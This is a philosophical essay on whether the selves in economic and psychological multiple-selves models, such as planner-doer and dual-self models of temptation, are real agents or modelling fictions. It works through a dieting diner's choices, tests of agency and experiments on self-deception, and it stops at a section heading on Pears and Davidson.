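# Are the selves in multiple-selves models real agents or modelling fictions?

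## What a multiple-selves model says, and what would make its selves real

A multiple-selves model describes one person as two or more agents with different aims, and explains what the person does by how those agents bargain, fight or take turns. Economists use such models to explain why people save too little, philosophers to explain self-deception, and psychologists to explain inner conflict in general. The agents go by names such as selves, interests and systems. Here, "sub-agent" means any part or phase of one person that a model treats as having its own aims.

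It is unclear whether sub-agents are agents in their own right or only devices of description. A sub-agent could be a principal (the party on whose behalf, and under whose direction, an agent acts) only if it is itself an agent.

### From one diner to two agents

A woman decides at noon to skip dessert that evening. At nine she orders cake. Such lapses are ordinary, but they are awkward for the standard economic theory of choice, which represents a person by one stable ranking of options. At noon she preferred to skip dessert and at nine she preferred to eat it, so no single ranking fits both preferences.

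The modeller sorts the woman's choices by time or motive so that each group fits its own preference ranking. The noon choices go to an agent who cares about her health next year, and the evening choices go to one who cares about the next ten minutes. The modeller then gives each agent some moves. The noon agent can book a restaurant that serves no dessert, and the evening agent can order anything on that restaurant's menu. Finally, the modeller works out what each agent will do, given what it expects of the other. The result explains why a woman who likes cake would go out of her way to eat where there is none. The planner-doer model in economics has this form.

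A model can divide a person into successive or simultaneous selves. Successive selves take turns being the whole person, so the noon self has her body, memory and voice at noon, and the night self has them at nine. Simultaneous selves exist at the same moment. When she looks at the menu, one part of her wants the cake and another wants to keep to the plan. A successive self clearly controls what she does during its turn, since no other self is present, but it may be no more than the woman herself at a certain hour. Simultaneous selves can confront each other and bargain, but they share one body, so something has to determine which of them controls it.

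Pettit (2020), in *My Three Selves*, gives a criterion of sameness over time that poses a problem for successive selves. An earlier and a later agent are the same if the experiences, tastes and intentions of the earlier one shape the memories, beliefs, intentions and actions of the later one in a way that nobody else's do. By that standard the diner looks like one agent. At nine she remembers the plan, and she knows the restaurant because she booked it. Only the link from her noon intention to her evening action has failed. Anyone who claims there are two agents here has to explain why that broken link outweighs the intact ones.

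### Three readings of the same model

Suppose that the two-agent model predicts the diner's evenings well. The person who uses it may still believe quite different things about her.

- On the literal reading, the sub-agents are agents in the full sense, with their own beliefs, aims and actions. Whoever holds this must accept that ordering the cake was the night self's act and not the noon self's, and that the two might differ in what they believe as well as in what they want.
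- On the subpersonal reading, the sub-agents are real parts or processes of the woman, but not themselves persons or full agents. This view needs evidence from inside her: for instance, one mechanism that reacts to food in sight and another that carries plans, which an investigator could find without relying on the very choices that suggested them.
- On the as-if reading, she behaves as if several agents made her up, and the model claims no more. Accurate predictions are all that this view needs. No discovery about her brain could refute it.

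Even the literal reading does not treat the sub-agents as persons. For Pettit, a person is an agent who can speak for herself and invite others to rely on what she says, above all by making pledges. By pledging, she gives up in advance the excuses that she misread her own mind or has since changed it. If the diner pledges to a friend at noon that she will have no dessert, she can use neither excuse at nine that night. If the night self were a second person, she could also say that somebody else made the promise, but friends do not accept that excuse either.

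### What "as if" can mean

Economists often say "as if", but they do not always mean the same thing by it. Lehtinen (2013), in *Three kinds of 'as-if' claims*, observes that a speaker who uses the common form "A behaves as if it were B" is not committed to the underlying proposition, "A is B". The uses differ in why the speaker does not commit to it.

Sometimes the speaker accepts that the claim is false even about behaviour. An economist may write that people behave as if they optimise, while knowing that they do not, because the result about the market would hold without that assumption. Used this way, the two-agent story misdescribes the diner's evenings but does not make a forecast of restaurant takings less accurate. A milder version leaves out causes too weak to matter, as when a physicist treats a stone as if it fell in a vacuum.

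In other cases a model gets the behaviour right but the psychology wrong. Milton Friedman's expert billiards player does not know the formulas of mechanics that give the path of the balls, but he shoots as if he did. Lehtinen's own example is a model in which voters calculate each candidate's chances from numerical signals. No real voter does this, but the model can still describe the causes correctly, because real voters do weigh how much they want a candidate against the candidate's chances. Similarly, a model could be wrong that there are two agents in the diner but right that two influences push her towards different choices.

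A modeller can also take no position on what happens in a person's head. When the game theorist Ken Binmore says that Eve, an imaginary chooser, acts as though she were maximising expected utility, his claim is true if her preferences meet certain consistency conditions, however she arrives at her choices.

Calling an assumption false but useful is different from taking no position on the mechanism, and the difference determines which evidence counts. Discovering two agents inside the diner would contradict someone who had called the two-agent psychology false, but not someone who had taken no position on it. The as-if reading, as defined above, takes no position. It is easily mistaken for a denial, but "the model need not claim that there are two selves" does not imply "there are not two selves", which needs its own argument. The as-if reading is also limited because, as Lehtinen points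 out, no as-if claim explains by itself why anything behaves as it does.

### Explaining persons and explaining their parts

The subpersonal reading takes its name from a distinction the American philosopher Daniel Dennett drew in *Content and Consciousness* (1969). As Drayson recounts in *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, psychologists had begun to explain a person's abilities, such as seeing depth, by dividing them into smaller abilities and attributing each to a subsystem that discriminates, evaluates or remembers. Dennett distinguished these subpersonal explanations from everyday personal ones, which are about people and what they feel and do, and he defended both as genuine psychology.

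Critics had two objections. The first was that what is true of a whole need not be true of its parts. Water is wet, for example, but its hydrogen atoms are not, so the fact that people think does not justify saying that parts of people think. The second was that explaining an intelligent agent by another intelligent agent inside it, a homunculus, raises the same question about the inner agent. Dennett answered the first objection by arguing that the parts can behave enough like persons for the same words to fit. He answered the second by arguing that the regress stops if each agent is explained by a team of less intelligent ones, down to parts so simple that nobody needs to credit them with mental states. This second answer helps fewer multiple-selves models than one might expect, because it requires the selves to be less intelligent than the person they make up. A noon self that foresees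 temptation and picks restaurants accordingly is about as intelligent as the diner.

Drayson stresses that Dennett separated two kinds of explanation and left open what things, if any, the explanations refer to. *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023) likewise applies the distinction to representations and not to items in the world. A successful subpersonal explanation of the cake example therefore doesn't by itself show that a subperson exists. That takes a further premise, such as the philosopher William Lycan's view that holding a belief just is having some department within oneself in a certain state. Hornsby (2000), by contrast, recommends Dennett's early position, which she says he later abandoned, and argues that mental causes can be recognised only at the level of the person. If she is right, it is hard to see how a part of the diner, rather than the diner, could want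 the cake.

### The intentional stance and real patterns

Dennett's later work offers a way to take sub-agents seriously without locating them in the head. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he calls a system intentional if we can at least sometimes explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. When we do this, we take the intentional stance. We assume that the system is rational, work out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. We could instead predict its behaviour from its design or its physics.

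Dennett argued in *Real Patterns* (1991) that beliefs and desires exist in the way that patterns do, and are not merely useful for prediction. His example is a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots, where each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so that five black bars appear. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, while sending "ten black, ten white, repeat" takes far fewer. If random noise changes some of the dots, the short description plus a list of exceptions still takes fewer than 900 bits, unless the noise changes so many dots that the list gets too long. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data takes fewer bits than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

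Dennett justifies attributing beliefs and desires in the same way. They let us easily predict that a man will duck when someone throws a brick at him, which we would have no hope of predicting by tracing photons and neurotransmitters. Unlike the philosopher Jerry Fodor, Dennett doesn't think beliefs must be separate structures in the brain, since many small processes can produce an orderly result without an equally orderly mechanism behind it. He still thinks that anyone who finds such a predictive pattern has found a difference in the world that affects what happens next. He calls his position mild realism.

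Mild realism allows a position between "real" and "fiction" for the diner's second agent. The two-agent description captures a real pattern if it predicts her choices better, or more briefly, than a description that leaves the second agent out, even if there is no second agent in her head. The claim can still be wrong, because predictions of her dinner choices based on the description will fail if the pattern is an illusion. The philosopher Don Ross has used this idea to defend the reality of competing interests within a person.

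A drawback of mild realism is that two observers may find different patterns in the same data, each treating as noise what the other treats as signal, and both may come out ahead over many bets. Dennett imagines two interpreters of a woman called Ella, with equally good records, one of whom predicts that she will decide to kill herself while the other disagrees. He holds that even her suicide need not show which of them was right about her beliefs. By the same reasoning, "two agents" and "one woman whose taste for cake grows as the cake gets nearer" might both describe real patterns in the diner's behaviour. A mild realist can therefore say that the two selves are real, but has no ground for denying that the one self is real too.

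An obvious objection is that this makes it too easy to count as an agent. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) counts any object as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it is rational. A thermostat seems to qualify, since we can predict that it will turn on the heating by assuming that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is at 18. Lehtinen, who places Dennett's stance among the silent uses of "as if", agrees that a thermostat does behave as if it wanted a steady temperature. If the night self is an agent only in this sense, calling it one tells us very little.

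*Real Patterns* supplies part of an answer. Saying that a thermostat wants and believes things doesn't make the description any shorter than "It closes the circuit below 20 degrees." But this leaves open how much shorter a description would have to be, and a stricter test seems desirable for a part of a person.

### Five tests of agency

No definition of agency commands general agreement. Pettit counts as an agent a simple robot that sets fallen glasses and bottles upright, because it registers the size and position of each object and fits its movements to them, and he excludes a sunflower that turns with the sun. Other writers ask for more, or for less. Five questions cover most of what they require and suit candidates that sit inside a person:

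1. **Aims.** Does the candidate pursue something of its own, which the other candidates do not pursue?
2. **Information.** Does it register facts, or miss them, independently of the others?
3. **Control.** Can it bring about an action by itself?
4. **Responsiveness.** Would it act differently if its actions had different consequences?
5. **Persistence.** Does it last, or come back, in a form that lets an observer identify it again?

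In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turned responsiveness into an experimental test for agency. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. Heading right gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and heading left with probability 0.30, so it heads right. The experimenter then lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The chances of getting the cheese are now reversed, so an agent switches to the left. A rock that happens to block a pipe fails the same test because it doesn't change when the pipe is widened.

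Further interventions show what the agent's goal is. If the mouse's position didn't affect whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, so position matters to it only as a means. It would still adjust to where the cheese is even if getting the cheese had no further effects, so getting the cheese is its goal.

One of Kenton and colleagues' cases comes close to a divided person. In an actor-critic system, a standard design in machine learning, the actor chooses actions using advice from the critic, and the critic adjusts its advice to match the reward that follows. A model with all the variables shows two agents with different objectives, while a model with fewer variables shows one agent that acts to get reward. They accept both models as accurate descriptions of the same system.

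Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is true of all agency. They define an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. Whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice. A stick in someone's hand can be counted as inside the boundary or outside it. Whether a system is the source of its action depends on which causal variables the model includes, a point they take from Kenton and colleagues. Anything that produces outputs can be assigned a goal, so a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees can be assigned the goal of setting 20 degrees, and a rock the goal of rolling downhill. A fixed rule for responding to inputs counts as adaptive if any change of output is enough, but not if the rule itself has to change. They call these choices together a reference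 frame, and conclude that we can't determine whether a system is an agent without one.

Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument, and leave an exact definition of a frame, and a proof, to later work. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is too strong, because once the frame is fixed, the experiment with the mouse has a definite result, and people can argue about whether the frame was a good one. They also mention predictive power, following Dennett, as a possible basis for choosing. Their argument does rule out claiming that the diner contains two agents, or only one, without specifying a frame, since a boundary around her skin may give a different answer from a boundary around her noon choices. It is fairest to choose the frame before seeing the result, and to use the same frame for every candidate.

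### A thermostat and a committee

A thermostat that switches on a heater whenever the room falls below 20 degrees has an aim only in the sense that it keeps the room near a setting somebody else chose. It has its own information, though only of one kind, it controls the heater by itself, and it persists from week to week. But it isn't responsive, because if someone replaced the heater with a machine that cools the room, the thermostat would still switch the machine on whenever the room was cold. Kenton and colleagues therefore deny that the thermostat is an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as one, because designers who knew about the cooling machine would have built the device differently. A habit of the diner's, such as reaching for whatever is sweet, might be like the thermostat in that it doesn't adapt to consequences, although the learning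 that produced it did.

A committee does better. Suppose that seven people run a swimming club and set its fees by majority vote. The committee's aim is to keep the club solvent, which need not be any member's own aim. Its information is whatever reaches the meeting, which may be less than the members know between them. It controls the fees, but only through its members' votes and the treasurer's signature. In *Discovering Agents*, a firm that learns its customers have become more sensitive to price will set a different price. The committee is responsive in the same way, because it will vote down a higher fee if it learns that the fee would drive swimmers away. Its minutes and rules let it persist even when every member has been replaced.

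The committee passes, or nearly passes, as an agent, but nobody concludes that an eighth person sits at the table, and each member has a better claim to be an agent than the committee does. The diner, by contrast, has a better claim than her parts. She passes all five tests before anyone divides her into selves, and each proposed self has to pass them separately. The night self must therefore want, know or do something that is not simply the woman wanting, knowing or doing it at nine o'clock.

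## The planner and the doer: whether choices can reveal two agents

The economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin developed the planner-doer model. Thaler traces it to a dinner party at which he put out a bowl of cashews for his fellow graduate students. They ate half of it, he took the rest away, and they thanked him. Standard theory can't explain their gratitude, because a person who can turn an option down should never be better off without it. Thaler retold the story in his 2017 Nobel lecture, which Chicago Booth published in adapted form.

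### A person modelled as a firm

Thaler and Shefrin (1977), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, model a person as an organisation with two members. A far-sighted planner wants the greatest total enjoyment over a lifetime, and a short-sighted doer cares only about enjoyment now. The planner is the principal and the doer its agent, so the planner controls the doer as a firm's owner controls a manager, through rules and incentives. It can impose a rule by committing the doer in advance, for example by leaving cashews in the pantry, or it can change the doer's incentives by making it feel guilty. Guilt reduces consumption, as a tax would, but also spoils some of the pleasure. Commitment avoids that loss, but it is often too rigid or unavailable.

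Thaler and Shefrin stop short of saying that two agents exist. In their 1977 abstract, they write of "modeling man as an organization". In their 1981 journal article, they assume the individual to be "both a farsighted planner and a myopic doer", which still leaves one individual. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) kept the phrase "assumed to be both" when it explained Thaler's prize. Thaler calls it a useful simplification to assume that the planner and doer maximise anything. Thaler and Shefrin do open the 1981 article by quoting a stronger claim from the writer Donald McIntosh, that self-control is paradoxical unless the psyche contains more than one "energy system", each partly independent of the others. But an energy system is not an agent, and McIntosh's claim fits the subpersonal reading better than the literal one.

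We cannot use the comparison with a firm to decide between these readings. We can identify a firm's owner and manager without a model of the firm, since they have different names and receive different pay, but an economist can infer the planner and the doer only from the choices they are supposed to explain. The question is therefore whether any pattern of choices can be explained only by two agents.

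### A game with the same solution as one person's problem

*A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2004) defines the two selves precisely enough to prove results about them. A patient long-run self faces a series of short-run selves, each of which exists for one period and cares about nothing after it. In each period, the long-run self first decides how much self-control to apply. Self-control lowers that period's enjoyment for both selves and changes what the short-run self prefers. The short-run self then acts.

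Suppose that cake gives the diner 4 units of enjoyment tonight but takes away 4 units of later health, while salad gives no enjoyment but adds 10 units of later health. Without self-control, the short-run self orders cake, and the long-run self ends up with 4 − 4 = 0. Suppose also that the long-run self can make the short-run self prefer salad, at a minimum loss of 4 units. Salad is then worth 0 + 10 − 4 = 6 to the long-run self, so it applies self-control and the short-run self orders salad. A single diner who cares about both tonight and later, and who loses 4 units of enjoyment whenever she passes up cake, also compares 6 with 0 and orders salad.

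Fudenberg and Levine proved that this match is general. They consider equilibria of the game, in which the short-run selves always do what is best for them and the long-run self could not gain by changing its plan. Every such equilibrium corresponds to a solution of one agent's problem, which is to maximise lifetime enjoyment minus the cost of self-control. Every solution of that problem also corresponds to an equilibrium. The theorem needs four assumptions:

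- self-control always costs something;
- enough of it can bring about any action;
- enjoyment varies continuously with what the selves do;
- the long-run self can break a tie in the short-run self's preferences at negligible cost.

The result holds because the short-run self only responds to the preferences it has been given. The long-run self therefore chooses the action in effect, using the least effort that will produce it, so it is both a party to the conflict and the one that settles it. The same reasoning applies when the diner chooses a restaurant with no dessert. At noon no cake is in reach, so the noon short-run self doesn't mind which restaurant she books, and the long-run self gets its way with almost no effort. A diner with only one self who dislikes the effort of resisting would make the same booking.

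Fudenberg and Levine find the language of several selves suggestive, but remark that their model can "equally well" describe a single self whose behaviour results from two interacting subsystems. They also say that the model's observable implications concern only people's actions, and they take no position on the exact form of the self-control behind those actions.

The five tests of agency give mixed results for these two selves. Their aims overlap, because they share tastes for tonight and differ only over later periods. They have the same information about dinner. Only the short-run self can order, and the long-run self can act only by changing what the short-run self wants. The short-run self would switch dishes if the cake were stale, but not if the cake did twice as much damage to her health next year. It also lasts one period, while the long-run self persists. But the modellers stipulated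 all of this, and others have written the selves differently. Fudenberg and Levine mention a model by Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo in which the short-run self does better on the test of information, because it knows something that the long-run self does not. The long-run self therefore has to offer it a choice of bargains. Yet Fudenberg and Levine conjecture that their own model, in which both selves have the same information, can explain the main behaviour that Brocas and Carrillo derived, a tendency to work more and consume more at the same times.

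Simultaneous selves can also be hard to distinguish from successive ones. In the rival "quasi-hyperbolic" model, a person is a series of selves, one for each period, each giving extra weight to its own present. Fudenberg and Levine apply both models to a consumer who withdraws pocket money from a bank and later spends it at a nightclub. With suitable parameters, the two models predict the same savings and the same response to an unexpected win at the club.

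Models with successive selves and Fudenberg and Levine's model with long-run and short-run selves can make different predictions about procrastination. In an example by Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, a person can write a report in any of four periods, giving up 3, 5, 8 or 13 units of utility depending on the period. For some parameter values, the successive selves write it in the second period, because the first self can rely on the second to do it. Fudenberg and Levine's person writes it at once or never. A person's choices can therefore be evidence against one way of dividing the person into selves, but that wouldn't show that the person is divided. In this example, an undivided optimiser would also write the report at once or never.

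### What a preference between menus reveals

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer took the opposite route in 2001. They started with a single person's choices and asked what those choices imply about temptation. Their data are choices between menus, such as the diner's choice of a restaurant at noon. They impose four conditions on her ranking of menus:

- it is complete and has no cycles;
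- it is continuous;
- mixing two menus with the same third menu, in the same proportions, doesn't reverse their order;
- the combination of two menus ranks no higher than the better one and no lower than the worse one.

The last condition departs from standard theory, in which a combined menu is exactly as good as the better of its parts. Under this condition, cake can lower a menu's value even if the diner never orders it.

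As Bénabou and Pycia, in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control*, restate the theorem, a ranking meets the four conditions if and only if two functions represent it. One, u, gives each dish its long-run value. The other, v, gives its temptation value. The value of a menu A is then

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y each range over the dishes on the menu. Let salad have a long-run value of 10 and a temptation value of 0, and let cake have 0 and 4. A menu with only salad is worth 10 − 0 = 10, and a menu with only cake is worth 4 − 4 = 0. A menu with both is worth 10 − 4 = 6. Gul and Pesendorfer interpret the missing 4 units as the cost of self-control. Their diner always orders the salad, but she would have enjoyed the evening more if nobody had offered her cake.

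The figure of 6 corresponds to her behaviour at noon, when she should be indifferent between a restaurant that serves both dishes and a lottery that sends her to the salad-only restaurant with probability 0.6 and the cake-only one with probability 0.4.

Bénabou and Pycia derived the same figure from a contest between two selves. Their doer cares only about temptation value, so it gains 4 if the diner eats cake instead of salad. Their planner adds long-run and temptation value, so salad is worth 10 to it and cake 4, a gain of 6 if the diner eats salad. Each self spends a resource to influence the choice, which Bénabou and Pycia compare to lobbying the parts of the brain that control movement. Each self's chance of winning equals its share of total spending.

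In equilibrium the planner spends 1.44 and the doer 0.96. At those amounts, either one's gain from spending slightly more would just equal the extra amount spent. The planner wins with probability 1.44 ÷ 2.4 = 0.6 and the doer with probability 0.4, so at noon the diner expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 from the mixed menu. This is the same 6 as before, but the 4-unit loss now comes from the risk that she will eat the cake instead of from a cost of resisting it.

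The match depends on Bénabou and Pycia's assumption that at noon she cares only about the long-run value of what she ends up eating. If she also subtracted the 2.4 units that the selves spend on influence, the menu would be worth 3.6 and the match would fail. Their model also contains three rankings of the dishes: the diner's at noon, the planner's in the evening and the doer's. If every ranking needed its own agent, the planner-doer model would have three agents, and other models would have more.

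Visible temptations do not distinguish the two-agent account from the single-agent one either. In Bénabou and Pycia's model, a salient cue, such as a dessert trolley beside the table, multiplies the effect of the doer's effort. If it multiplies the effect by 1.5, the odds of choosing cake rise from 2:3 to even, and the menu's value falls to 5. In Gul and Pesendorfer's single-agent model, the menu's value is also 5 if the trolley raises the temptation value of cake from 4 to 5.

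### Counting the cakes

The two accounts predict the same choice of restaurant but different orders at dinner. A single diner for whom resisting temptation takes effort orders salad every night, while the planner and doer order cake on four nights in ten. An observer who saw what she ordered each night could therefore tell the two accounts apart.

Much of this advantage disappears if temptation varies randomly. Suppose there is only one agent, a diner for whom resisting cake makes the evening worth less. On four nights in five, cake has a temptation value of 2.5, so she resists and the evening is worth 7.5. On the fifth, its temptation value is 12, so she gives in and the evening is worth nothing. At noon the menu is still worth 0.8 × 7.5 = 6, but she now eats cake 20 per cent of the time, so lapses alone are not evidence of a second agent.

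A different single diner matches the planner and doer exactly. She never struggles and orders what she most wants at the time, but the weight she gives to long-run value changes from night to night and is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. She orders salad when 10 times the weight is more than 4, or when the weight is above 0.4. She therefore eats salad on 60 per cent of nights and cake on 40 per cent, and at noon the menu is worth 6.

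In 2012, the economists Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman published the general result in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*. They compared people who resist uncertain temptations with effort with people who give in to whatever desire they happen to feel. Any ranking of menus that fits the first kind of person also fits the second, if the strength of the second person's temptation varies smoothly enough. An observer therefore cannot tell from menu choices alone whether anyone is exercising self-control. Dekel and Lipman also proved that the observer can distinguish the two kinds of person by combining the menus they choose with what they then order.

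Suppose the menu also has a third dish, frozen yoghurt, with a long-run value of 7 and a temptation value of 2. The menu's value is still 6 in all three accounts, but they predict different orders.

| Account of the diner | Salad | Yoghurt | Cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diner who always resists, at a cost of 4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A planner and a doer who compete for influence | 60% | 0% | 40% |
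| One diner whose weight on long-run value varies | 33% | 38% | 29% |

In the planner-doer account, the planner wants salad and the doer wants cake, so neither wants the compromise, yoghurt. In the third account, the diner orders yoghurt on nights when she gives moderate weight to long-run value. If a real diner switched between salad and cake and never ordered yoghurt, the planner-doer account would fit her choices better than either of the other two.

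Even this would not reveal two agents. Bénabou and Pycia built their account in two steps. The first describes one individual who sometimes loses control, with a probability equal to the extra temptation of cake divided by the extra long-run value of salad, here 4 ÷ 10. The second derives that probability from a contest between planner and doer. A single diner who loses control with that probability chooses as the planner and doer do, on any menu and any night. Her description is also shorter, since it has no budgets, prizes or equilibrium. By Dennett's standard for real patterns, the lapses are a pattern worth describing, but adding a second agent does not shorten the description.

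### Whether evidence beyond choices can decide

If choices do not settle how many agents there are, an economist may conclude that the model was never about inner agents. Moscati (2023) defends this view in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too* for current models of individual decision-making in general, including quasi-hyperbolic discounting and models with temptation. His term "as-if" covers both taking no position on the mechanism a model posits and calling that mechanism false, two attitudes that Lehtinen separates.

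Moscati's first argument is that the mechanisms are too demanding. In the leading psychological model of choice under risk, a person transforms probabilities, takes differences between them, multiplies each difference by a value and adds up the results. Expert theorists find the calculation hard, and research on mental arithmetic suggests that ordinary people could not do it every time they choose. He answers the suggestion that they do it unconsciously by arguing that the only support for an unconscious calculation is its success in accounting for choices, which is also the only support claimed for an as-if model. His second argument is that real preferences are often incomplete, inconsistent or unstable, unlike those in the models. His third is that psychologists explain the same choices by emotions, personality and cognitive ability, and nobody has established which causes are the right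 ones.

The first argument works against a literal planner and doer, because nobody ordering dessert solves a pair of equations in order to spend 1.44 and 0.96 units of influence. But it does little to weaken the subpersonal reading, since two processes can push a person in different directions without calculating anything. The third argument is a stronger objection to that reading. If emotions, habits and personality all affect what the person orders, an economist needs a reason for grouping them into exactly two parts.

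Moscati considers two realist replies. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List hold that anyone who accepts a well-established theory should accept, at least provisionally, the mental states it posits. Moscati answers that decision theory has no well-established theory, only several respectable ones that posit conflicting mental states. The philosopher Uskali Mäki argues that a model with false assumptions can still isolate a real mechanism. Moscati objects that this presupposes that scientists already know roughly what the mechanism is. His objection seems too strong, because a scientist can guess at a mechanism, interfere with it and see whether behaviour changes as predicted. Moscati limits his case to the present state of decision theory and allows that a realist account may become the most plausible one.

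Fudenberg and Levine use evidence of this kind. They cite brain imaging that links impulsive and planned behaviour to different areas, although they call the fit between their model and the brain "crude". They also cite an experiment on cognitive load (the burden of holding something in mind), published by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin in 1999. Subjects memorised a two-digit or seven-digit number, then walked to a table and chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. When the desserts were real, 63 per cent of those with the seven-digit number chose cake, against 41 per cent of those with the two-digit number. When the desserts were shown in photographs, the figures were 45 and 42 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

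Fudenberg and Levine identify the long-run self with cognitive processing, and suggest that a memory task makes self-control more costly by using up its resources. This is better evidence than a preference between restaurants, because the experimenters interfered with one supposed part of the person and the choices moved in the predicted direction. But a diner who is a single agent can also have a cost of resisting temptation. If remembering a long number raised her cost of passing up cake from 4 to 11, salad would be worth 10 − 11 = −1 to her and she would order the cake. Fudenberg and Levine say the successive-selves model could also explain the result if load made each self more impatient, though they find their own explanation more natural. The experiment supports the view that remembering digits and resisting cake draw on something in common. This evidence about a process inside the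 person fits the subpersonal reading, but it doesn't show that the process has aims of its own.

The same idea leads to a prediction about menus. If self-control is a limited resource, resisting a strong temptation should take more than twice as much effort as resisting one half as strong. Suppose this effort reduces the value of a dish by half the square of the temptation that the diner passes up. Offered salad and yoghurt, she orders salad, which is worth 10 − 2 = 8 to her against 7 for yoghurt. When the restaurant adds cake, salad falls to 10 − 8 = 2 and yoghurt to 7 − 2 = 5, so she switches to yoghurt even though she doesn't eat the cake. Gul and Pesendorfer's model rules out this switch, because in it the choice between two dishes never depends on a third. But the switch isn't evidence of a second agent, since Fudenberg and Levine explain it by the increasing effort of self-control,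 and Dekel, Lipman and Aldo Rustichini explain the same preferences by uncertainty about what will be tempting.

Shefrin now takes a more realist line than the 1977 paper did. In *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models* (2025), he matches the doer to the fast, automatic thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, and the planner to the slow, deliberate thinking of System 2. Shefrin argues that the evidence of the past three decades favours this picture over the game between successive selves, in which every self deliberates. If he is right, the doer is real in some sense, but also less like an agent. An automatic response to food in sight need not adapt when its consequences change, which makes it more like the thermostat than the committee.

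Embrey (2019), in *A Review of Economic Dual-Self Modelling*, gives the strongest practical reason for caring about the mechanism. He objects that the standard model treats the decision process as a black box, although anyone who designs a policy needs to know how people decide. A diner may order cake because she has thought about next year and given it little weight, or because she has not thought about next year at all. Asking her to wait a minute and consider the consequences might change her order in the second case but not in the first, so an experimenter could find out which applies. Embrey calls each of these ways of deciding a self, which he defines as one possible decision criterion. A criterion can supply an aim, but it has no information of its own and leads to no choice until the diner applies it.

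## The self-deceiver and Faust: test cases from Elster's The Multiple Self

Economists divided the person to explain choices. In *The Multiple Self*, a collection first published in 1986, Elster (1987) asked philosophers and psychologists, as well as economists, whether the self is a unity or whether we should conceive it "without metaphor as divided". Five of the nine chapters concern self-deception. The other four are by George Ainslie on competing interests, Thomas Schelling on the mind as a consumer, Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause on Goethe's Faust, and Serge-Christophe Kolm on the Buddhist theory that there is no self.

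In his introduction, Elster sorts the divisions that other writers had proposed. Some concern beliefs. In a loosely integrated self, a person fails to bring to mind in one context what she knows in another, and in self-deception she somehow keeps herself from bringing it to mind. Others concern motives. Faustian selves want different things at the same time, successive selves want different things at different times, and hierarchical selves arise when a person has preferences about her own preferences. Elster also includes Freud's divided mind and patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated.

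Pathological cases aside, Elster advises readers not to take talk of several selves very literally. He thinks there is normally exactly one person, who may have trouble coordinating her beliefs and may have conflicting motives. She has to sort these out herself, with no homunculi to fight it out for her. This denial goes further than the as-if reading, so it needs support from cases. Self-deception and Faust's two souls are good test cases because self-deception seems to divide a person's beliefs, while Faust's two souls seem to divide his desires.

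### Deceiving oneself about one's heart

Ordinary deception takes two people. A dealer who sells a car with a bad gearbox knows about the fault and intends to hide it, while the buyer knows about neither the fault nor the plan to hide it. If one person plays both roles, she must believe both that the gearbox is bad and that it is fine, and she must carry out a plan that would fail as soon as she noticed it. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, names the philosophers David Pears and Donald Davidson among the many writers guided by this comparison with ordinary deception. Dividing the self-deceiver into parts seems to remove both puzzles, since one part can know what the other doesn't.

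Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tried to produce self-deception in the laboratory. They recruited 38 undergraduates for a study that was ostensibly, according to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), about the "psychological and medical aspects of athletics". The students held a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could bear it, exercised, and then repeated the immersion. Before the second immersion, the experimenters told them that people have one of two types of heart, one healthier than the other, and that tolerance of cold after exercise shows which type a person has. Some students heard that a healthy heart raises tolerance, and the others heard that it lowers it. The story was false, but even students who believed it had no reason to think they could improve their hearts by changing how long they kept their arms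 in the water, because that time could only be a sign of health, not a cause of it.

The students' times shifted in whichever direction the experimenters had linked to a healthy heart. One group held out longer and the other gave up sooner, so neither numbness nor practice can explain both shifts. Most students denied trying to change their times. Those who denied it were more inclined to conclude that their hearts were healthy than the few who admitted it. That makes sense, because a time changed on purpose is no evidence of a healthy heart.

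The results don't require that one part of each student knew what she was doing and hid it from another part. A student who expected to be healthy, and therefore expected the cold to bother her less, may really have felt it less. Another may have wanted to stay in and done so without forming any belief about why. Neither student would be holding two contradictory beliefs or hiding anything from herself.

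Quattrone and Tversky's second experiment supports the same conclusion. Students read about an election, and more of them said they would vote when they were told that the result depended on turnout among people who shared their views. One student's vote doesn't cause like-minded strangers to vote, though it may be a sign that they will. The students could think this way without keeping a secret from themselves.

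Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, explain how one person can deceive herself. They distinguish setting a quantity from observing it. A reading of 60 kilos on a bathroom scale is evidence of someone's weight, unless she pushed the needle there herself. On their account, people can misjudge what their own behaviour indicates when a task is vague enough for them to treat something they set as something they observed. The three tested this in four experiments in which people tracked dots. Holding an arm in water for as long as one can bear is vague in this way, because there is no clear moment at which discomfort becomes unbearable.

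### Pears's sub-system and Davidson's boundary

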